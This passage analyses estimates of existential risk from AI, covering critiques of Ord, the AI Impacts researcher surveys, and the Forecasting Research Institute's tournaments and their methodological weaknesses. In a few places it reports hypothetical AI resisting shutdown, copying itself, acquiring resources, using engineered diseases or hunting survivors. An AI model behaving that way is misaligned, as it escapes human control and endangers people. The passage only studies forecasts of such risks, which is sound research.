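Beyond these disputes over the size of the estimates, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the estimates reflect the values of the small community that produces them. They call this community's outlook the "techno-utopian approach". In their account it combines three beliefs: that technology should help people become something better than human, that the best future contains as much wellbeing as possible, and that the distant future matters overwhelmingly. They think few people hold all three. In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broad family of theories to which the second belief belongs.

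These values affect the estimates because they shape how the event is defined. Under Bostrom's definition, a world in which people live sustainably and equally for a billion years without major technological progress counts as an existential catastrophe. Ord's definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, sounds more neutral, but he wants humanity to make itself safe first and only then reflect at length on what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell whether humanity's potential is safe before deciding what it consists of. They also note that the media often report Ord's one in six as a risk of extinction, which people with very different values could agree on.

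Cremer and Kemp also question the evidence for Ord's largest estimate, which is for AI. They say it relies on a survey of machine-learning researchers that is of doubtful value for this question. They worry that putting a number on such a judgment makes it look scientific to people outside the field. They also worry that researchers favour dangers for which they can describe a complete path to extinction. Ord's volcanic estimate, for example, is for supereruptions, although a smaller eruption near vital infrastructure could cause failures across the world. The choice of dangers then affects policy. *The Precipice* recommends research on making advanced AI safe, whereas people with other values might prefer to delay or stop its development.

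The survey gave Ord a rough date for advanced AI, not the chance that it ends in catastrophe, so his estimate depends less on the survey, and more on his own judgment, than Cremer and Kemp suggest. MacAskill and Ord are both leading advocates of concern for the distant future, but their totals differ by a factor of about 17. That shared outlook may still have influenced which dangers everyone in the field estimates.

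Cremer and Kemp's own text shows how easily an estimate's original terms can be lost when it is cited. They write that scholars put the chance of existential catastrophe over the coming century at one in six or at more than one in four. The second figure appears to be Bostrom's from 2002, which had no time limit.

Defenders of explicit numbers reply that people who avoid them often rely on unstated judgments instead. Beard and colleagues argue that a society can't choose between dangers, or weigh a technology that reduces one risk and increases another, without some idea of how large the risks are. Published numbers also make disagreement visible, as in Fodor's review. If Ord had written only that AI was a serious danger and Fodor that the danger was exaggerated, readers couldn't have known that their estimates differed by a factor of 200. This is a good reply to people who want no numbers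 at all, but Cremer and Kemp accept that risk analysis will always be partly subjective and mainly want analysts to state their assumptions.

Their most practical proposal is to study extinction risk separately from the question of which futures are worth having. An estimator could do this by giving one probability that everyone dies and another that people survive but permanently lose their prospects. Readers who don't share the estimator's idea of a good future could then use only the first number. Ord's table combines the two, so readers can't tell from it how likely he thought extinction was.

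## Surveys of AI researchers, 2012 to 2026

Ord took his rough date for advanced AI from a survey of machine-learning researchers. Such surveys also cover how the technology will affect humanity. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an early one in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people from four groups: participants at two conferences about advanced AI, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. Assuming that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, the 170 respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run outcomes. On average they gave 18% to the worst outcome, an existential catastrophe, but the most cited authors gave it only 8%. Two-thirds of the respondents were conference participants, so the overall average mostly reflects the views of people interested enough in advanced AI to attend a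 conference about it.

In 2016 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, put a similar question to a much broader sample in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). It repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with nearly identical questions. The 2024 results still seem to be unpublished. Katja Grace, who has led all four waves, wrote in October 2025 that they were "coming soon", but AI Impacts had not posted them on its blog by January 2026. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used the 2023 answers as its human comparison. Most of the evidence on AI researchers' views on extinction therefore comes from answers given in October 2023, which Grace and colleagues published as a preprint in January 2024 and in a journal in October 2025.

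### Invitations, payment and random assignment

AI Impacts invites people to its surveys based on their publication record. For the 2023 wave, it collected the names of about 21,800 researchers who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 of the addresses didn't work. Of the remaining 18,459 researchers, 2,778 (15%) responded.

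The organisers tested whether payment would raise the response rate by offering $50 to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, and the organisers then extended the offer to everyone. They estimated that the questionnaire took 16 minutes. They announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so that researchers worried about risk would have no special reason to take part.

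Software randomly assigns each respondent a subset of the questions and, on some topics, one of several wordings. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups that saw different wordings must come from the wording and not from the people. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Some readers saw only 655 answers to a question about extinction within 100 years and wrongly concluded that everyone else had skipped it, when only some respondents had been shown it.

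### The four questions

Almost all respondents answered two questions that mention extinction. In one, the overall-impact question, they had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point. This term means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

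At the end of the survey, each respondent received one of three extinction questions. Half received the general version: "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly ..." The loss-of-control version replaces "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The 100-year version adds "within the next 100 years" to the general wording.

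| Question, 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall impact "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Through loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Researchers disagreed widely on all of the questions. The middle half of the answers to the general question covered 19 percentage points, and the standard deviation of 23 points was larger than the mean.

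The last column counts respondents who gave "at least 10%". The paper uses that wording in one place and "a greater than 10% chance" in another, but the first must be correct. If 51% had given more than 10% on the loss-of-control question, the median would have been above 10%, and it was exactly 10%. The difference matters because many respondents answer exactly 10%.

### Why the share ranges from 38% to 51%

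Part of the range would appear even if everyone answered carefully. A 100-year limit excludes later disasters, so it makes sense that fewer respondents gave a probability of at least 10% with the limit (41%) than without it (47%).

The loss-of-control result makes less sense. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could end in extinction; someone might also use AI to design a virus, for instance. The answer to the loss-of-control question should therefore be no higher than the answer to the general one, but its median was twice as high and its mean was 3.2 points higher. Chance alone would produce a difference in means that large less than once in a hundred surveys. Naming a mechanism probably made the disaster easier to imagine, an effect similar to the unpacking bias that Sandberg and Bostrom mentioned in their report on the Oxford survey.

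Respondents gave the lowest figures on the overall-impact question, which asked them to assume that high-level machine intelligence exists. They gave an average of 9% to an "extremely bad" impact, and then nearly the same people gave an average of 16.6% across the three extinction questions. Those questions did not include the assumption, which should have made the estimates lower, if anything.

The answer format may explain why the general question had a much higher mean than the overall-impact question but the same median. On the overall-impact question, respondents divided 100 points among five outcomes, so giving 50% to the worst one left only 50% for the other four. When respondents give a single probability, 50% is an easy way of saying "I have no idea". Some respondents may also imagine people living comfortably under machine rule, and so not consider disempowerment extremely bad.

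A writer can accurately cite the same survey as showing that "over a third" or "more than half" of AI researchers see at least a 10% risk. The higher figure comes from the question about the narrowest cause.

### Changes since 2016

The median probability given to an "extremely bad" impact was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between 2022 and 2023, however, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. A reader who saw only the mean and the share would conclude that researchers had become much less worried.

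The answers to the extinction questions don't support that reading. The mean for the general question was 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023, and for loss of control it was 20.5% and then 19.4%. Both medians stayed the same. The 2022 figures are less reliable because they come from only 149 and 162 answers, but comparing the two years shows no sign of a fall by a third. A change in the sample doesn't explain the discrepancy either. AI Impacts invited authors from two conferences in 2022 and from six venues in 2023, but the 2023 respondents from the original two had much the same opinions as the rest. A larger share of respondents also finished the questionnaire in 2023 (95%, up from 73%), which may have contributed to the discrepancy.

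Over the same period, researchers considerably changed their forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence would be feasible. They gave it a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 wave, by 2060 in 2022 and by 2047 in 2023. The estimated danger stayed at 5%, even though the forecast moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, leaving less time to prepare. Perhaps respondents think the timing makes little difference. Or perhaps they didn't calculate the 5% from how they expected events to unfold, and so don't revise it when they learn more about those events.

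The 5% figure has been stable, but not every survey has produced it. Grace and colleagues cite a survey that Baobao Zhang and others conducted in 2019 among authors at the same two conferences. Of 2,652 people invited, 524 took part, and their median estimate for an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%.

### The 85% who did not answer

The most obvious criticism of ESPAI is that 85% of the people it contacted didn't take part, so those who did may be unusually worried about AI. Grace answered this and other criticisms at length in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on 31 October 2025.

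Grace first points out that the response rate is ordinary for a survey of this size. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, but about 10% is typical when the organisers invite more than 20,000 people. Evidence about who took part is more useful, because a survey with an ordinary response rate can still have a biased sample.

Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 people who hadn't responded. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the others, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee, which might have raised the estimates if eminent researchers are less worried, as Müller and Bostrom's results suggest. In ESPAI, however, 56% of respondents with more than 10,000 citations gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome,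 close to the 58% among all respondents. People in Asia were also less likely to respond. Researchers who had studied there gave a higher median on the extinction questions (10%, compared with 5% for North America and Europe), so a fuller response from Asia would probably have raised the estimates.

Committed AI safety researchers may well be more eager to take part in Grace's survey, but they can't have produced the median. Grace's best evidence for this is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines still gave a median of 5% on the extinction questions. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought about these impacts "a great deal".

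The percentages in one of the journal paper's tables can't be right, though they seem to show a much larger effect of prior thought. The table reports that 71% of those who had thought a lot about the subject put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. But another table in the same appendix gives a median of 5% for people who had thought more, which is impossible if 71% of them answered above 10%. The percentages would also require almost nobody in the middle group to have answered above 10%, or the share for all respondents would exceed 38%. On the extinction questions, the paper gives medians of 9% for people who had thought more and 5% for people who had thought less, a much smaller gap.

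Grace's evidence is weaker against the opposite problem, that sceptics were less likely to respond. If researchers who see at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome were more than about 1.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else, they would make up less than half of all the researchers invited, and the true median would be below 5%. Response rates differed by at least that much between some demographic groups.

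There is little evidence on how many people decline to respond because of their views. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link for explaining their decision, and only twelve used it. Two of them wanted, among other things, to prevent consequences they expected from such research. Grace takes this to suggest that opinions might account for something like 10% of non-response, though she thinks that unlikely. If the 10% is right, all of these people would have answered below 5%, and the other non-respondents resemble the respondents, then about 53% of researchers would still give at least 5%, which is just enough to keep the median from falling below 5%.

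The claim that a substantial minority of AI researchers sees a serious danger is much better supported. Even if those who gave at least 10% on the overall-impact question were twice as likely to respond to the survey as everyone else, they would still make up 23% of the field.

People who start the survey but don't finish it are a smaller concern. In 2023, 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Grace calculates that if the missing 5% were the least worried people, and the least worried 5% of the rest had skipped the extinction question, the median would still be 5%. This argument is weaker for 2022, when more than a quarter of respondents didn't finish.

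### Questions that bring up extinction

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined a 2023 survey invitation after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions take an "AI-doomer, existential-risk" perspective. On this view, asking researchers how likely AI is to cause extinction already promotes the idea that it might.

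Grace replies that half the respondents rated everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before any question mentioned extinction. AI Impacts also tested its questions by having people think aloud as they answered. Four different wordings all produced medians of 5% or 10%.

All four wordings mention human extinction, so their agreement does little to answer Dietterich. Comparing them can show whether a time limit or a named cause changes the answers, but not what researchers would have said if nobody had raised the subject. The organisers' random assignment allows a better test. If people who had just rated misinformation and inequality gave the same extinction estimates as people who hadn't, the context would seem to matter little. The anonymised answers are public, so anyone can make this comparison.

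Wording had very large effects elsewhere in the survey. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better than people by 2047, but didn't give the same chance for every occupation until 2116, even though occupations are made up of tasks. The question format mattered too. People who were given a probability of 50% and asked for a date put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while the answers of people who were given dates and asked for probabilities implied 34 years. Grace and colleagues say that such effects are evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts.

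Some critics suspect that the organisers want alarming results because of who funds them. The 2023 survey received money from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also support work on AI risk. Grace replies that such surveys are easy to fund, and that about $100,000 of the money went to respondents to make the sample less biased. Readers can inspect the questions and data themselves.

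### What respondents mean by 5%

Another criticism is that people who aren't used to small probabilities may say 5% when they mean "very unlikely". The main evidence is that the college graduates gave far lower answers in the "1 in X" format.

Grace doubts that this explains the researchers' answers. Someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, and it would be odd if only those near the median had meant something tiny. The college graduates' result is a single, surprising finding, and nobody knows whether the lower answers were more accurate. If the high figures were a slip, further thought should bring them down, but researchers who have thought more about AI's effects give similar or higher figures.

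The argument about whole numbers is convincing on rounding, but it doesn't address titotal's explanation, which was modesty. Someone who says 5% out of modesty has no tiny number in mind to round up. The evidence from people who have thought more about AI is ambiguous, as Grace and colleagues recognise, because those who find AI frightening have a reason to think about it more. It could help if AI Impacts randomly assigned some respondents in its next wave to the "1 in X" format, to see whether people trained in mathematics react as the graduates did.

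It is also unclear what event the 5% refers to. AI Impacts added "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to include every future that amounts to the end of humanity, even if some people survive. As a result, the survey, like Ord's table, gives no separate figure for extinction. Grace lists the ambiguity of the wording among the survey's main weaknesses. Some respondents commented that they were thinking of other disasters, and Grace sees some evidence that literal extinction makes up only a small part of the total. If extinction makes up a fifth, for example, a respondent who answered 5% would put the risk of extinction at 1%.

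### Experts in AI, not in forecasting

Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents have no special skill at forecasting and that experts often predict their own fields poorly. The answers also differ so widely that most of them must be far from the truth. Averaging can't fully correct these errors, because people who attend the same conferences and read the same papers probably share many of them.

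Grace gives two reasons for surveying researchers anyway. First, the survey disproves the old claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. This holds even if the researchers are wrong about the danger, because the claim is only about what they believe. Second, governments have to act on some guess about the future, and a large group of informed people probably guesses better than one unnamed official. This second reason justifies taking the survey into account, but not relying on its exact figures. Grace agrees, and suggests responding to the results with more careful analysis instead of acting on the precise numbers. A cost-benefit model that uses 5% as the probability of extinction therefore relies on the survey more heavily than Grace recommends.

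### Worries instead of probabilities

A survey can avoid Dietterich's objection by asking an open question. A team at University College London (UCL) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team's account of the survey, answers its title question with "Our survey suggests not". The team values the responses as evidence of how the people who build AI see its risks, not as predictions.

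The UCL result is mostly consistent with ESPAI, because a researcher may put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. ESPAI's respondents seem to think this way. When they rated how much concern 11 scenarios deserve over the next 30 years, 86% said that the spread of false information deserves "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by extreme concern, and a powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were not set right came seventh. Together, the surveys suggest that many AI researchers think extinction is possible but worry more about other risks.

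Grace considers ESPAI the stronger of the two surveys. By Grace's account, the UCL team had a response rate of 4%, excluded about a fifth of the completed questionnaires, and reported no effort to measure bias from non-response. Grace is not a neutral judge, but a 4% response rate leaves more room for bias than ESPAI's 15%. The UCL survey's open question, however, gives respondents no hint about which danger the organisers have in mind.

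Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a late-2026 policy survey favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. In ESPAI's 2023 wave, only 35% of respondents said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% preferred faster progress. Opinion may have shifted as AI advanced over those three years, but the questions also differ, because slowing frontier AI is narrower than slowing all AI progress. The comparison also depends on who was invited to the newer survey and which answers they could choose from. A preference for slowing down is not an estimate of the probability of extinction, and respondents could hold it because they are concerned about jobs or cyberattacks.

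### AI safety leaders and other selected groups

People who work on AI risk give much higher figures than AI researchers in general. In February 2026, leaders and prominent thinkers in that field answered a survey for the Summit on Existential Security, and 59 of them agreed to make their answers public. Their median p(doom) was 25% and their mean was 34%.

| Who answered | Event | Median | Mean |
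|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents, 2012–13 | Existential catastrophe, if machines can do most jobs | – | 18% |
| 524 conference authors, 2019 | "Extremely bad" impact, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2% | – |
| 2,704 AI researchers, 2023 | The same | 5% | 9% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment through AI | 5% | 16.2% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Nearly the same | 40–60% | 50.5% |
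| 59 AI safety leaders, 2026 | Existential catastrophe through AI | 25% | 34% |

Wording can explain only part of the gap between the safety leaders and the AI researchers. In ESPAI's 2023 wave, changing the extinction question moved the median from 5% to 10% at most. An effect of that size would still leave the leaders' median two and a half times the researchers'. The Harvard audience answered almost the same question as the general ESPAI group, and its estimate was even higher. Timing may have contributed to both gaps, since the 2023 answers are now old, but the ESPAI median didn't change during the seven years of rapid progress before 2023. The choice of respondents is therefore the most likely main cause.

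People who think AI is likely to be catastrophic have a strong reason to work on preventing it, so a survey of AI safety leaders will produce high estimates whatever the true risk. But these leaders have also studied the arguments more closely than most AI researchers, so their estimates may be high because they understand the risk better. A survey of opinions can't distinguish between these explanations.

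A close community can also make its members' answers more alike. In the discussion of *existential risk from ai survey results*, an earlier survey with unexpectedly high estimates, participants suggested that some respondents had anchored on a forum debate about the survey, and that others might have wanted to please an organiser known to consider the risk high. The 59 safety leaders also largely know one another's views, so their answers probably provide much less information than 59 independent ones would.

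Selection also affects surveys of ordinary AI researchers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Someone who thought advanced AI would probably kill everyone might choose another career and never appear in a sample of conference authors.

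Estimates can depend even more on how bad an event must be to count than on who answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts in late 2025. They judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if current practices continue. A catastrophe in this study could be a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so the result is less alarming than it sounds next to ESPAI's. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the median estimate for 2030 was 1% with rapid AI progress and 0.08% with slow progress.

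Different expectations about the pace of AI progress might explain why AI safety leaders and other researchers disagree so much. For the period up to 2100, the institute's panel gave a median estimate of 10% if AI progresses rapidly and 2% if it progresses slowly. This fivefold difference is as large as the one between the safety leaders' 25% and the AI researchers' 5%. If the safety leaders expect faster progress, the two groups could largely agree about how dangerous a given pace of development would be. Asking both groups how likely rapid progress is, and how likely extinction would be with and without it, could show whether they do.

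## The 2022 forecasting tournament and how its forecasts fared

Each researcher answers ESPAI once, in about 15 minutes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's XPT, participants had months to think, opponents to argue with and money for good answers. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar's summary of the AI results, written with the institute, swaps these two numbers, but it also says that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so there can't have been only 80.

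About 30 of the experts specialised in AI and 15 studied existential risk in general. The others worked on nuclear weapons, biological threats or the climate. Two analysts classified the applicants by their publications and careers, and a third helped settle their disagreements.

### Rewarding answers about 2100

Participants first forecast alone and wrote down their reasons. They then worked in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, which the organisers later merged into mixed teams. In the fourth and last stage, each mixed team read another team's forecasts and arguments before its members gave their final answers. The organisers offered prizes for explanations that helped others forecast better, and rewarded accuracy on questions whose answers would be known early.

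The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts about that year, so they used reciprocal scoring for every date after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the closest predictions scored best. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a 2022 proposal for tournaments of this kind, recommends this method. The idea is that someone predicting the answer of a careful, well-informed group, without knowing its members' quirks, can do no better than work out the right answer and assume the group will do the same.

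The logic fails when a participant thinks the others are wrong. Someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 20%, but expects superforecasters to say 0.4%, scores best by predicting 0.4%. Participants in the XPT could record both numbers, but the reward then depended on knowing other people's opinions, and there was no direct reward for the 20% estimate.

Participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates of extinction risk from AI. Among the top fifth on this measure, called reciprocal scoring, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters and 3% for all AI experts. The 0.24% figure comes from only five people. Hadshar points out that superforecasters outscored experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members have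 spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. There is some evidence that people who score well on this measure also forecast the near future accurately, but there is none yet for the distant future.

### The medians

In the tournament, extinction meant that the human population fell below 5,000, which is slightly broader than everyone dying. A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years. The table gives the median probability of each by 2100.

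| Cause | Who answered | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | Experts | 20% | 6% |
| Any cause | Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Other natural events, such as asteroid impacts | Superforecasters | 0.05% | 0.0043% |

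The figures for pathogens come from a survey held after the tournament, because the institute's funders worried that openly discussing engineered diseases could spread dangerous information. The experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction through nuclear war was 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' median.

Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests this is because people in bunkers and on remote islands would live through a war, whereas an AI could hunt for survivors. Most participants still seem to have expected some people to survive an AI catastrophe. The experts' median for extinction through AI was a quarter of their median for an AI catastrophe, and the superforecasters' was less than a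 fifth. In the 2008 Oxford survey, the corresponding medians were equal.

The superforecasters' medians for extinction from individual causes add up to about 0.47%, less than half of their 1% median for extinction from any cause. The Oxford survey had a similar but proportionally smaller gap. Rounding may explain some of the gap here, since many people whose total is slightly below 1% will write 1%.

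Hadshar says that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between risks, though not on how large each risk is. This is roughly true for nuclear war and natural events, but not for AI. Ord put the risk from AI at 100 times the risk from nuclear war, while the superforecasters put it at five times. Their estimates would therefore support very different ways of dividing a budget between reducing AI risk and reducing nuclear risk.

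In the teams' written summaries, forecasters who doubted that AI would cause human extinction thought that killing everyone would be extremely hard logistically, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little from the effort of reaching them. They also expected people to defend themselves and governments to keep AI away from critical systems. Others replied that an AI could use many methods, including engineered diseases and attacks on supply chains, might gain new ones by improving itself, and would need to succeed only once. They also expected companies to hand over control to AI because doing so would be efficient.

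After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that changes the world as profoundly. The median estimate for extinction by 2100 was then 1% among superforecasters and 6% among AI experts. During the tournament, the same superforecasters had given 0.225% for extinction through AI, and the same experts about 2%. Hadshar concludes that superforecasters "more than quadruple" their estimate if AGI arrives.

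That conclusion is shaky, because the later question was about the probability of human extinction given AGI, not the probability of extinction caused by AI. If the question is read literally, the answers should be compared with the estimates for extinction from any cause. Those were also 1% and 6%, so assuming AGI seems to have made no difference. Many respondents probably understood the question to be about AI, but nobody can tell how many.

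### Who took part, and why few changed their minds

Selection is a problem for the XPT, as it is for surveys. In the tournament report, about 42% of experts and 9% of superforecasters said they had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and has long treated extinction as a priority. The experts' higher estimates may therefore come partly from the social circle they were recruited from, and not from what they know about AI or nuclear weapons. Recruiting was difficult, and many of the experts who signed up later left. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement give dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Experts willing to spend months debating extinction may not be typical of their fields.

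Another result makes it doubtful that expertise explains the disagreement. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and disease. Specialised knowledge of AI shouldn't make anyone more worried about disease, so some of the disagreement is probably about how fragile the world is in general.

Few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. Karger and colleagues write that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as Bayes' theorem prescribes, but less so if they mostly looked for confirmation of what they already thought. Looking for confirmation is safer on questions about 2100, because no result will embarrass the forecasters. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme long-range forecasts, but not extreme short-range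 ones, and overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run. This fits their explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that the worried participants expected the danger to come late.

The discussions may also have been too limited to persuade anyone. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more concerned about AI, wrote that the debate was spread over 59 questions, with each participant asked to focus on at least 15. He would have preferred to spend the time on a few central disputes, such as how suddenly AI might overtake people. He noticed nobody in his part of the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning, and found that many superforecasters regarded recent progress in AI as hype. Another participant reported that only about a third of the team joined the discussion. Someone else who took part recalled people who gave an event a higher chance of happening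 by 2030 than by 2050.

These anecdotes come from a few of the 169 participants, and some careless answers wouldn't change the medians much. But the medians make each group look more united than it was. Excluding zeros, the superforecasters' highest estimate for extinction through AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times their lowest. Some superforecasters answered exactly zero, which a log-odds pool can't handle.

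The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which changed many people's view of AI. In May 2023 the institute asked a few participants whether they wanted to revise their forecasts, and they mostly didn't. Some readers changed their own estimates more than the participants had. The blogger who writes Astral Codex Ten had put the risk of extinction from AI at 33%, but lowered it to between 20% and 25% after seeing the results, despite finding the sceptics' arguments weak.

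### Anchoring and the "1 in X" experiment

The organisers gave participants background notes with earlier published estimates. Four of the seven estimates for AI were 5%, and the others were 1 in 10, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. Some of these probably share an origin. The range of 0 to 10% matches Pamlin and Armstrong's estimate, which drew on the 2008 Oxford survey, and that survey's own figure was 5%. The 0.05% matches Fodor's estimate. Hadshar's later comparison table gives Fodor's estimate as 0.0005%, a hundred times too low, possibly because someone mistook 0.0005, the decimal form of 0.05%, for a percentage.

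The list may have pulled the answers towards 5%, which is plausible given the AI experts' median of 3%. One participant, who had given 22%, suspected that many others took Ord's 10% and a similar estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith as the most alarming positions available and didn't want to sound crazier. Another remembered people who used Carlsmith's chain of probabilities with their own numbers. The superforecasters had the same notes and still ended at 0.38%, so any anchoring effect wasn't strong enough to keep them near 5%, though they might have gone even lower without the list.

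The lack of movement during the tournament doesn't show whether the earlier estimates in the notes influenced the forecasts, because they could have done so before participants gave their first forecast. To find out, the organisers would have needed to withhold the list from a random half of the participants. Without such a comparison, the XPT can't count as an independent check on those estimates, and a writer who cites it alongside Ord and the Oxford survey should mention that its participants had seen earlier figures.

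The institute did run a comparison on the public, in which the college graduates' median for extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. Their median for extinction through AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. In the follow-up that produced the lower figures, respondents first saw ten examples of probabilities, from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) to a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million).

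The follow-up gave respondents both a new answer format and a list of examples, several of them very unlikely, so either change could have caused the drop. In the online discussion of the results, some people blamed the format, arguing that people asked for a percentage tend to answer between 1 and 99. Others blamed the examples. One person proposed a cheap way to separate the two effects, which was to show one group rare events in percentages and another group common events in the form "1 in X".

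The experiment also doesn't show which answer is better. A person who has just read about lightning and presidents may give extinction a similar probability without thinking further about it. The relative sizes of the risks stayed roughly the same, with AI accounting for 40% of the total in one format and 50% in the other. People may have a usable sense of which dangers are larger even if their absolute numbers mean very little.

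An employee of the institute, speaking personally, thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible to the effect of the format, because the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is reasonable, but even a much smaller effect could still matter. If the new format had divided the experts' 3% estimate by only a thousandth of the factor by which it divided the public's, the result would have been about 0.005%. Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". He still defended publishing the numbers, because they give people in policy debates a stated position to disagree with.

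### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The Forecasting Research Institute followed the XPT with a smaller project on AI alone, which addressed some of the complaints about thin discussion. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. According to the institute, the concerned group, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. In Karger's judgment, they largely understood one another's arguments by the end, but their views had hardly converged.

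The organisers also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about the long-term risk. If the two sides disagreed because they expected different things from the next few years, events would settle the disagreement fairly soon. Karger was sad to find little sign of this. The best crux would close the gap by only about one percentage point, averaged over its possible answers.

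One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude that a leading model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would raise the sceptics' estimate from about 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only a 1% chance of happening. If it didn't happen, a consistent sceptic's estimate would fall only to 0.09%. Because the sceptics thought the finding so unlikely, they could expect the answer to change their estimate very little.

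The groups' headline figures differed, but their answers to some other questions were similar. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant fields. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, that one of a set of bad outcomes would occur within the next thousand years. These outcomes included extinction, and the loss of at least half the population together with a large fall in wellbeing.

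A constant risk of 0.12% every 77 years adds up to about 1.5% over a thousand years. The 30% covers a wider range of outcomes than the 0.12%, but probably not twenty times wider, so the sceptics seem to expect most of the danger after 2100. Their 0.12% reflected a view about timing more than a belief that AI is safe, so quoting it without the date changes the claim.

### The 2025 check

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-range questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, and both did better than the educated public.

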